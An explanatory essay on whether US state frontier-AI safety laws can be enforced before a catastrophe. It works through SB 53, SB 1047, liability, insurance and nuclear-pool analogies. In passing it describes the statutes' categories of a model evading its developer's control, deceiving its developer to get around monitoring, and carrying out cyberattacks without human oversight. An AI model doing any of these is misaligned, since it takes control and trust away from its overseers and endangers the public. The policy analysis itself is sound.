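# Can AI laws aimed only at catastrophic harm be enforced before harm occurs?

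## What would it mean to enforce a law against AI catastrophes before one happens?

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models. Three American states have enacted one: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in 2026. They aim to prevent catastrophes, meaning events that kill or badly injure dozens of people or destroy property worth more than a billion dollars. Biased hiring tools, fake videos and most other complaints about AI fall under different laws.

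A penalty imposed after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims. To prevent one, officials must be able to act against a company whose product has not yet hurt anyone. Lawyers call this *ex ante* enforcement, meaning penalties, orders or refusals of permission that do not require anyone to have been harmed. *Ex post* enforcement means liability or punishment that begins only after harm has occurred.

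### The models and the dangers

All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

Computing power is not dangerous in itself. Its appeal to a lawmaker is that a developer can work out the figure before training begins, and an outsider can in principle check it. California's law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to weigh both points each year when it recommends whether to update the definition. (The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.)

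The Legislature's findings for SB 53 name three dangers: hacking with the help of AI, biological attacks, and loss of control. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, describes the worry that AI could make it easier for people outside any government to develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Attackers can use a list of such vulnerabilities to break into systems, though defenders can also use it to patch them. Loss of control means that a model evades the developer or user who is running it.

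The abilities that make a frontier model dangerous also make it useful. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a draft of the bill, says a frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic". That rules out the simplest preventive law, a ban on the dangerous capability, because the ban would also block the benefits.

### How the statutes define a catastrophe

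California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) targeted "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

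SB 53 has the number. Its term is "catastrophic risk": a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
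- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York adopted the same definition almost word for word when it rewrote its law in 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as lost property, so a stock market slump after an AI accident cannot by itself make the accident a catastrophe. Illinois's version is "virtually identical" to the other two, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law and the amended New York law take effect on January 1, 2027.

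The wording moved a good deal between 2024 and 2025, and mostly in one direction.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "mass casualties", no number | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | at least $500 million | more than $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
| What counts together | one cyberattack or a series | a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | a single incident |
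| Cyberattacks | the model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions | the model conducts or assists an attack | the model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Model evading control | no separate heading | yes | yes |
| Catch-all for comparable harms | yes | no | no |

Halving the casualty figure between the two versions of SB 53 widened the law, but the other late changes narrowed it. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that costs hospitals $2 billion. Under the July draft, the risk of such an attack counts because the model assisted it. Under the plain wording of the enacted text, the attack falls outside the second heading because humans supervised the model throughout, and it fits neither of the other headings. If a model acting alone instead committed two hundred thefts of $10 million each, the total would also be $2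 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the thefts were "a single incident."

A risk also does not count if it comes from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model (the statutory name for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). An official assessing whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen therefore has to know what someone could already learn from a library or search engine. European law is broader on nearly every point. CSIS found that the EU's approach also covers infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm.

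For enforcement, the important word in SB 53 is "risk". SB 1047's definition described an event, while SB 53's describes the possibility of one, in which fifty people might die. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the Legislature didn't specify how probable the deaths must be to meet either term.

### Some vocabulary, from the road

California drivers must obey two speed laws at once. The first sets a maximum of 65 miles per hour on most of the state's highways (Los Angeles County Department of Public Works, *Speed Limits*). This is a rule, a legal requirement whose content the lawmaker fixed in advance. The second, the "basic speed law" in section 22350 of the Vehicle Code, prohibits driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road (Justia, *CA Veh Code § 22350*, 2024). This is an open-ended duty, like a duty to drive with reasonable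 care, and an official or a court decides case by case what it requires.

Lawyers call an open-ended duty a "standard". This is easy to confuse with a safety standard, which is a stated level of safety, or set of practices, that a product or developer must meet. For example, a new car must be able to stop within a set distance.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), a widely used economic analysis, distinguishes rules from open-ended duties by whether their content is set before or after people act. Rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to determine the right number for a speed limit, for example. Open-ended duties take more work to follow and apply. Under a duty to drive prudently, every driver has to guess what a court would call prudent, and the court then has to decide. Kaplow's analysis also predicts that people will follow a rule more closely when they can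 easily find out what it requires of them. With a speed limit, drivers can check whether they are complying by glancing at the speedometer.

Two other kinds of law are process requirements and licensing. A process requirement is a duty to plan, test, document or report, with no required safety result. For example, a state might order every bus company to write, publish and follow a safe-driving policy, without setting a speed limit. A company with a lax policy could comply by following it. SB 53 consists mainly of process requirements. Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator approves it, just as a learner may not drive alone until they pass a driving test. Curl and Rozenshtein class licensing and compulsory testing before release among the preventive tools, and incident reporting among the responsive ones.

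Rules are commonly enforced before harm occurs and open-ended duties after it, but open-ended duties can also be enforced before harm. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, observed that inspectors usually check compliance with speed limits and fire codes whether or not anything has gone wrong, while courts examine negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, only after a crash or a fire. The basic speed law, section 22350, sets no numerical limit, yet an officer who sees someone doing 60 in thick fog can write a ticket before any collision.

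A vague duty can be enforceable before harm occurs. For example, a duty to drive carefully in fog can be enforced before a crash because the officer, the driver and the judge all know roughly how fog affects stopping distances and what tends to happen when people drive carelessly in it.

### A working test

A law is enforceable before harm if it has four things:

1. a duty specific enough for someone to breach;
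2. evidence of breach that officials can obtain before harm occurs;
3. an official able to judge that evidence;
4. a remedy that acts in time.

The 65 mph limit passes easily. It sets a specific number, a radar reading provides the evidence, and a traffic officer can read the radar and stop the car. The driving licence requirement also passes, even though it applies to learners who have done nothing wrong. The law requires learners to demonstrate competence, the road test supplies the evidence, a trained examiner judges it, and refusing the licence keeps the learner from driving alone.

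Each condition can fail while the others hold. A speed limit on a road with no police or cameras sets a clear duty, but there is no evidence of who breaks it. With AI, the third condition is demanding because someone in government has to be able to tell expert-level help with a nerve agent from a confident but muddled answer. The fourth depends on speed. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that an attack on critical infrastructure can unfold too fast for any later remedy to matter, so an order that takes a year of litigation may come too late.

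### Why catastrophes strain the second condition most

A radar reading of 80 mph is evidence of a breach only because someone had already decided, with some basis, that 80 was too fast for that road. When no statute fixes a road's speed limit in California, traffic engineers set it after a survey. According to Los Angeles County's Department of Public Works, they consider nearby development, pedestrians and cyclists, roadside conditions, the history of reported collisions, and the speed at or below which 85 percent of motorists already drive. Using that speed assumes that most drivers choose a reasonable one. The collision history provides some check on this assumption, because a road where most drivers misjudge the danger will tend to have more reported collisions.

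Enforcing a speed limit depends on evidence of how fast the car was going and of how dangerous that speed is on that road. The officer at the roadside needs only evidence of the car's speed, because the survey has already assessed the danger.

Shavell gives a hypothetical example in which sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut a restaurant's long-term risk of fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm. The sprinklers reduce expected harm by (0.04 − 0.01) × $100,000, or $3,000, so requiring them is worthwhile as long as checking that they are installed costs less than $1,000 per restaurant. Restaurants catch fire often enough that a fire authority could count the fires and replace these numbers with real ones.

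Unlike with the restaurant, we can't calculate from past incidents how much a given safeguard reduces the chance that a frontier model contributes to an incident with more than fifty deaths, because there is no series of such incidents with and without the safeguard to compare. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature recorded a "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", but cited no past event.

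Limiting the law to catastrophes makes this worse. If a law covered every injury involving an AI model, cases would accumulate, and after some years officials might know which practices tend to precede harm. A threshold of fifty casualties from one incident leaves few or no cases to learn from. Even after a first catastrophe, officials would know little about other kinds. For example, a biological attack would provide little evidence about how a model might escape its developer's control.

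Curl and Rozenshtein argue that waiting for harm lets society learn from it and adjust the law, whereas prevention requires someone to predict the harm and risks a law that covers too much. They think prevention is worth more when the harm is hard or impossible to undo. Mass death is the clearest case, so the argument for acting early is strongest where there is the least past experience to learn from. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned governments in a passage quoted by the Assembly committee that early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but late ones may prove impossible. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom wrote that "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he also objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

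There are two substitutes for a record of catastrophes. One is a proxy test, which uses something measurable, such as how well a model answers hard virology questions, as a sign of the risk that nobody can measure directly. Its value depends on how closely the test result correlates with the risk, which is hard to establish without a record of catastrophes.

The other is to collect near misses, which again depends on the statutory definitions. Under SB 1047, an "artificial intelligence safety incident" included the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or a critical failure of the controls around it, even if nobody was hurt, so long as the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives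 its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The bill's July 2025 draft counted any unauthorized copying of the weights, but under the enacted version, copying a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody has yet been hurt as a result.

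## Why not wait for the harm and make the developer pay?

Officials wouldn't need evidence in advance if the law let developers release whatever models they liked and made them pay for any harm that followed. A developer that expected to pay for a catastrophe would have a reason to prevent one, and it knows more about its own model than any official does. It could remove virology papers from the training data, hire more people to watch for misuse or delay a release, whichever reduced the danger most for the money. If someone invented a better safeguard, the developer could adopt it without waiting for a legislature to amend a rule.

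Anthropic took a similar position in 2024, when it asked California to rely on deterrence instead of enforcement before harm occurs. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, should be the main way to govern frontier AI, not a stopgap until regulators arrive. Weil favours strict liability over negligence, so that a company would pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, as Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*.

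### When liability works better than regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal in 1984, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

1. whether the injurer or the government knows more about the risk;
2. whether the injurer could pay for all the harm;
3. whether the injurer might never face a lawsuit;
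4. how much each system costs to run.

Developers know more about their systems than officials do, which favours liability, though less than it first appears. They have the training data, the internal test results and the engineers, but they have no more past catastrophes to learn from than officials do. They may also be overconfident, and a developer that thinks a catastrophe is ten times less likely than it is will value every precaution against it at a tenth of its worth. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the company willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest is probably also the one that most underestimates the danger. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.)

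A developer might well escape liability. Terrorists who release a pathogen may never reveal which model helped them, or they may have used several. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for some harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because victims would struggle to prove who caused them. Even if victims trace an attack to one model, its developer can blame the attacker. Nuclear operators, by contrast, remain liable for harm by outsiders if they failed to secure the plant, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI companies should bear similar responsibility.

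Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts spend nothing on accidents that never happen, while inspectors draw salaries every year. The saving is small for frontier AI, because there are few developers to inspect and even a large agency would cost little compared with a catastrophe. Lawsuits can also take decades. The last litigation over the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant ended in 2003, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

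Shavell concluded that activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment generally need direct regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that combining liability with regulation is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may be unable to pay or may never be sued.

### How much a developer has to lose

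The remaining factor, ability to pay, lends itself to arithmetic. Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they can't pay in full what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how such people behave. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of a catastrophe given that spending, and *H* the harm. Society wants to minimise the total cost of precautions and expected harm:

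*x + p(x)H*

A company with assets *A* can't lose more than it has, so it minimises:

*x + p(x) × min(H, A)*

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 40,000 people and courts would award $10 million for each death, for a total of $400 billion. A developer with $5 billion in assets can buy a precaution for $1 billion that cuts the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution reduces expected harm by 0.005 × $400 billion, or $2 billion, so it is worth twice its price. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss falls by only 0.005 × $5 billion, or $25 million, far less than the $1 billion it would spend.

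Precautions are slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt, because victims can't later collect money it has already spent on safety. Trout discusses this effect, which Shavell's model leaves out for simplicity. In the example, including it raises the developer's saving from $25 million to $30 million.

Today's largest developers have far more than $5 billion. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a share sale in October 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand. With that much at stake, the precaution would save Anthropic $655 million, which is still less than the precaution's price. The company would need to have $200 billion at stake to break even.

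However, in a bankruptcy shareholders would lose the company's future profits as well as its cash. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) described Anthropic as a $965 billion company. At that valuation the owners could lose the full $400 billion, so the precaution saves them $2 billion and they should buy it. The same is true for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, whose market values Trout puts in the low trillions.

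The developer's incentive also depends on whether liability is strict or based on negligence. Under strict liability, the precaution halves the developer's risk of having to pay. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so if a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, buying it removes the whole 1% risk. That lowers the break-even point to $100 billion. Shavell shows more generally that limited assets do less to weaken the incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability.

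| What the developer could lose | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it buy the $1 billion precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million | no |
| $131 billion | $655 million | $1.31 billion | only under negligence |
| $400 billion or more | $2 billion | $4 billion | yes |

So for the richest developers, inability to pay no longer keeps liability from working at this level of harm, and it matters even less near the $1 billion damage threshold in the state laws. It becomes a problem again for worse catastrophes. If a pandemic did $10 trillion of harm, halving a 1% risk of it would be worth $50 billion to society but only about $4.8 billion to the owners of a $965 billion company. The owners would turn down any precaution that cost between those two amounts.

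The chance of not being sued reduces the developer's saving further. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay the full $400 billion but expects only a 40% chance of being held liable would save $800 million in expected damages by spending $1 billion, so it would again refuse.

Victims also can't collect shareholder value. A company's shares might be worth little after its model caused a mass disaster, and suppliers would have claims of their own. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, for example, at roughly $800 billion.

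Trout reached a similar view of the largest companies in 2025, when Anthropic was valued at only about $60 billion. Trout found that the technology giants could survive a $20 billion liability but many startups could not. Trout concluded that inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care, and put more weight on the race for market share, overconfidence, and the fact that a company pays for its own safety research while competitors share the benefit. Trout expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. But $20 billion is a twentieth of the harm in the example above, so a company that could survive that liability might still be unable to pay for a large catastrophe.

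### Compulsory insurance

One fix is to require developers to buy insurance. The insurer can pay what the developer can't, and if it charges careful developers less, they have a reason to be careful before any harm occurs.

Shavell's 1986 model shows that compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can observe how careful the developer is. Otherwise the premium is the same whatever the developer does, and full cover leaves the developer with no financial reason to take care. Without insurance, it would at least be risking its own assets. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility whose insurers can't tell how well it trains the operators of its nuclear plant. An AI insurer could easily confirm that a developer has installed a filter against misuse, but would find it much harder to judge whether the filter would stop a determined biologist.

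The record of real insurers is mixed. Trout cites car insurers, who jointly funded a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles withstand crashes. In other cases, insurers have hired lawyers who buried damning information, which reduced their clients' liability while increasing the risk of harm. According to Trout, insurers are most likely to improve safety under these conditions:

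- the possible losses are large and rare, so the insurer can't afford to wait for claims to teach it about the risk;
- the customer is a large company, which makes close monitoring worth the expense;
- the insurer specialises in the risk, or is a mutual, meaning that its customers own it;
- liability is clear and strict, so that legal manoeuvres save less money than preventing harm.

Trout thinks frontier AI could meet these conditions, but probably not without government help. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, designed to encourage the formation of a single specialised insurer for the few major developers. Developers could not satisfy the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

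The insurance market is also small compared with the possible harm. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. If the developer with $5 billion also bought $20 billion of cover, the precaution would save it and its insurer a combined $125 million, an eighth of the precaution's cost. Insurers also have to price the risk. Trout's case studies, which include cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, suggest that insurers can usually price known dangers but struggle with ones nobody has thought of.

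### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate, and proposes collecting some of the money before such a disaster happens. If a model causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, and the case shows that the model could have done something far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk. By February 2026 Weil was combining this with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

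Suppose a weakness in a model creates a 1% chance of a $400 billion catastrophe and a 20% chance of a smaller accident. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $4 billion. To charge the developer for all of that expected harm when the smaller accident happens, a court would have to award $4 billion ÷ 0.2, or $20 billion. This would punish the developer before any catastrophe, but only after the smaller accident had harmed someone.

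Smaller cases do reach court, such as California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026. But the award is hard to set because the court has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. If it put that chance at 0.1% instead of 1%, the award would fall from $20 billion to $2 billion. A developer with $5 billion couldn't pay the larger sum anyway.

Weil also acknowledges that companies might eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic danger. Weil would therefore allow these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. Courts couldn't adopt the scheme without changing the law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary, notes that current American law requires victims to prove negligence and limits punitive damages.

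### The nuclear insurance pool

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. The total is about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing above that limit, and Congress decides whether victims receive more. In return, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

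No American accident has used up the first $500 million. The largest payout, for Three Mile Island, was about $71 million. But a disaster like the one at Fukushima in 2011 would exceed the cap. Damages to the public there have passed $90 billion, while the cap for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy that spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims can count on the money and may receive it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

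A similar pool for AI would guarantee victims some compensation, but the cap would weaken the incentive to prevent harm. With liability limited to $16.3 billion, the $1 billion precaution would reduce expected payments by only about $82 million, no matter how rich the developer was. Part of that saving would go to the developer's competitors, because they would share the payments.

In principle, companies that share the cost of an accident have a reason to monitor one another. But Trout notes that although Congress added the shared layer of coverage for nuclear accidents in 1975, operators formed no effective body to regulate themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

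Nuclear law can work with a weak financial incentive because it does not rely on liability to keep reactors safe. Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap on liability could reward AI developers for adopting rigorous safety practices, with a federal body to certify them. That body would need to know which practices make a model safe enough.

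### What would a court count as reasonable care?

Courts have previously decided what reasonable care requires with new technologies. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. Sailors knew the danger storms posed to barges and how weather warnings helped.

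A court could try the same comparison with the $1 billion AI precaution. If the precaution cuts the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, it saves $2 billion in expected harm, and a careful developer would buy it. If it cuts the risk only to 0.9%, it saves $400 million, and a careful developer could reasonably do without it. The verdict depends on a difference of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of an event that may have happened only once. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to guess that chance and how the court would estimate it.

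A court could instead borrow a standard that someone else has written. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts can already give weight to voluntary documents in negligence cases, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. But someone still has to decide what the document should require, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to make this decision, because the developer pays however careful it was. But the developer must still work out which precautions are worth buying, and its insurer must work out which ones justify a lower premium. If the insurer can't tell whether a safeguard halves the risk or does nothing, it has no basis for offering a discount.

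## What happened when California tried to write a duty that applied before harm?

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions by September. Much of the rewriting concerned what developers had to show about a model before any harm occurred. The first version called for developers to rule out dangerous abilities. By June, they needed a safety plan that gave enough assurance against danger, and by the end of August, the requirement was to have taken care.

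### Ruling out a hazardous capability

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, meaning one that made the bill's critical harms significantly easier to cause. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model. A capability counted even if it emerged only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to bring it out.

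Under the bill, the developer would judge its own model and certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The one definite way to qualify was for the model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities, or than one that had already qualified, which did not help a company building the most capable model yet.

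A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, but it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify which test results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, so the developer still had to decide what evidence would show that a model lacked one.

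Suppose biologists spend three months trying to get a model to help them make a pathogen, and it never gives them anything useful. That is some evidence that the model is safe, but better prompts or a month of fine-tuning might have worked. Honest executives could disagree about whether that evidence is enough to sign the certificate.

In April the California Legislature made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". It also excused developers that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith, as long as they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they met the other duties. In early June the Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

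The California Chamber of Commerce still complained that developers could not know whether a model qualified for the exemption until they had trained it, and could not train it until they knew (quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The second claim was wrong, because a developer without an exemption could train its model by meeting the bill's other duties. But the Chamber was right that the bill required developers to judge a model that did not yet exist. The committee removed the exemption.

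### Assurance against unreasonable risk

The committee's June amendments required every developer covered by the bill to have a protocol providing "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm".

This wording contains one threshold for how large the risk may be and another for how sure the developer must be that the risk is no larger. A developer might be 95% sure that its model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe was below one in a thousand, but only 60% sure that it was below one in a million. The bill did not specify whether either would satisfy the duty.

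The committee also tightened the limit on release by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier text required them to "refrain" from doing so, which the committee thought arguably meant only that they had to try. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before release. The committee said the bill did not create a state-sponsored licensing regime, but the certificate would have worked like a licence, because a developer could not have released its model without one.

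### Anthropic's case for deterrence

On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The company agreed that AI could soon make catastrophes possible and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent them. It objected mainly to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". As the bill stood, the state could seek large penalties from a developer whose protocol was inadequate, even if nobody had been hurt.

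Anthropic said this might suit a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research". Its example was its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which senior staff, including the chief executive, had worked on for months. The first product launch under the policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in lighter enforcement, but the example is a good one because the company had written the rules itself and wanted them to work, yet could not tell in advance what they required.

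Anthropic argued that the state might "simply be wrong about what is actually effective" in preventing a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Division would have to write standards for a fast-moving field without having built a frontier model. If it chose the wrong standards, developers would spend money on useless precautions, possibly for years.

Anthropic proposed that the state require each large developer to publish a safety and security protocol but leave its contents to the developer. Before harm occurred, the state could act in only three situations:

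- the developer failed to write, publish or implement a protocol;
- the developer made materially false statements about its protocol;
- there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the protocol's quality in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose weak protocol materially contributed to the catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

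The first two grounds are much easier to enforce than a duty to provide reasonable assurance. If a company's protocol promises three months of testing by biologists, an official can check the records to see whether the tests took place. But the company could comply by promising only two days of testing and completing them. The pressure to promise more would come mainly from the threat of liability, which may deter too little when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

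Anthropic did not define "imminent", so it is unclear how much the exception for imminent risks would matter. If police learned that a terrorist group was using a model to prepare an attack, the risk would surely qualify. It is harder to say whether the exception would cover a newly released model that could help some unknown person make a weapon in the next few years. If "imminent" requires an identifiable attack, the state can respond to emergencies but can do little about dangerous releases. If it covers any release of a sufficiently dangerous model, officials have to judge how dangerous the model is, which Anthropic doubted they could do.

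### The complaint that the duty was vague

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener its objections on August 2. It pointed out that the bill described "reasonable assurance" only as less than certainty, and that AI safety had no standard metrics, so neither auditors nor companies would know what to measure. Courts could eventually settle the meaning, but the firm expected the uncertainty to discourage development until then.

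The firm was most concerned about the certificates. A senior officer had to describe, under penalty of perjury, the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause. The firm acknowledged that perjury requires a willful falsehood, but argued that officers would still fear prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. The firm also suggested that a law this vague might be unconstitutional, particularly with criminal penalties attached.

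### Reasonable care

Wiener amended the bill again in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout because models can behave unexpectedly and developers can't foresee every harm. The amendments also removed the perjury provision and the Frontier Model Division, and gave the division's main remaining tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency.

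The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the legal standard from how confident the developer could be about the model to how the developer had behaved. In the example of the biologists, a court would ask whether a careful developer would have tested for longer or in other ways, rather than how much assurance three months of failed attempts provided.

The final text, as the California Legislature passed it at the end of August, listed four things for a court to consider:

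- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", which mattered because a developer's competitors might be careless too. If every developer tested for two days, that would look normal, but a court could still find the whole industry careless, as the court did with the tugboats that had no radio.

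The bill also kept its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and that ban did not mention care. A developer might do everything a careful company would do and still end up with a model too dangerous to release. To decide whether a model could be released, somebody still had to judge how dangerous it was and how much danger was acceptable.

In every version of the bill, the Attorney General had to sue and a court made the final decision, but the August amendments changed what the court could order before harm occurred.

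| | Introduced, February | Committee version, June | Passed, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer had to show | it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or its protocol gave reasonable assurance against harm | its protocol gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | it took "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Who checked first | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, plus accredited auditors from 2028 | Attorney General, plus yearly independent audits from 2026 |
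| Fines before harm | for any breach | for any breach | only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Injunctions before harm | only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | for any breach, under the ordinary rules for injunctions |

So the amendments swapped the conditions for fines and injunctions. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as withdrawing a model. Calvin noted that California courts grant one only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, a standard he called high but reachable. Mass death is irreparable, but the Attorney General would still have had to persuade a judge that the model threatened it.

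The new condition on fines could have protected developers that didn't follow their own protocols. If a company skipped the biological tests in its protocol and released the model, the breach would be easy to prove. But to fine the company before harm occurred, the Attorney General would have to show that the model posed an imminent risk, and the best evidence of that might be the results of the tests the company never ran. Anthropic's July proposal would have allowed enforcement for the skipped tests alone. If that enforcement included fines, the final bill gave the state less power in such a case than Anthropic's proposal would have.

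Where fines were available, they could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. A newly trained model fell under the bill only if that computing power cost at least $100 million. At that minimum, the largest possible fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The audits would now start two years earlier, in 2026, and take place every year. Developers would have to publish the auditor's report, with sensitive passages removed, and give the Attorney General the full version on request. But developers would no longer need a certificate before releasing a model, so a company could receive a damning report and keep selling the model unless the Attorney General went to court.

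### Was reasonable care clear enough?

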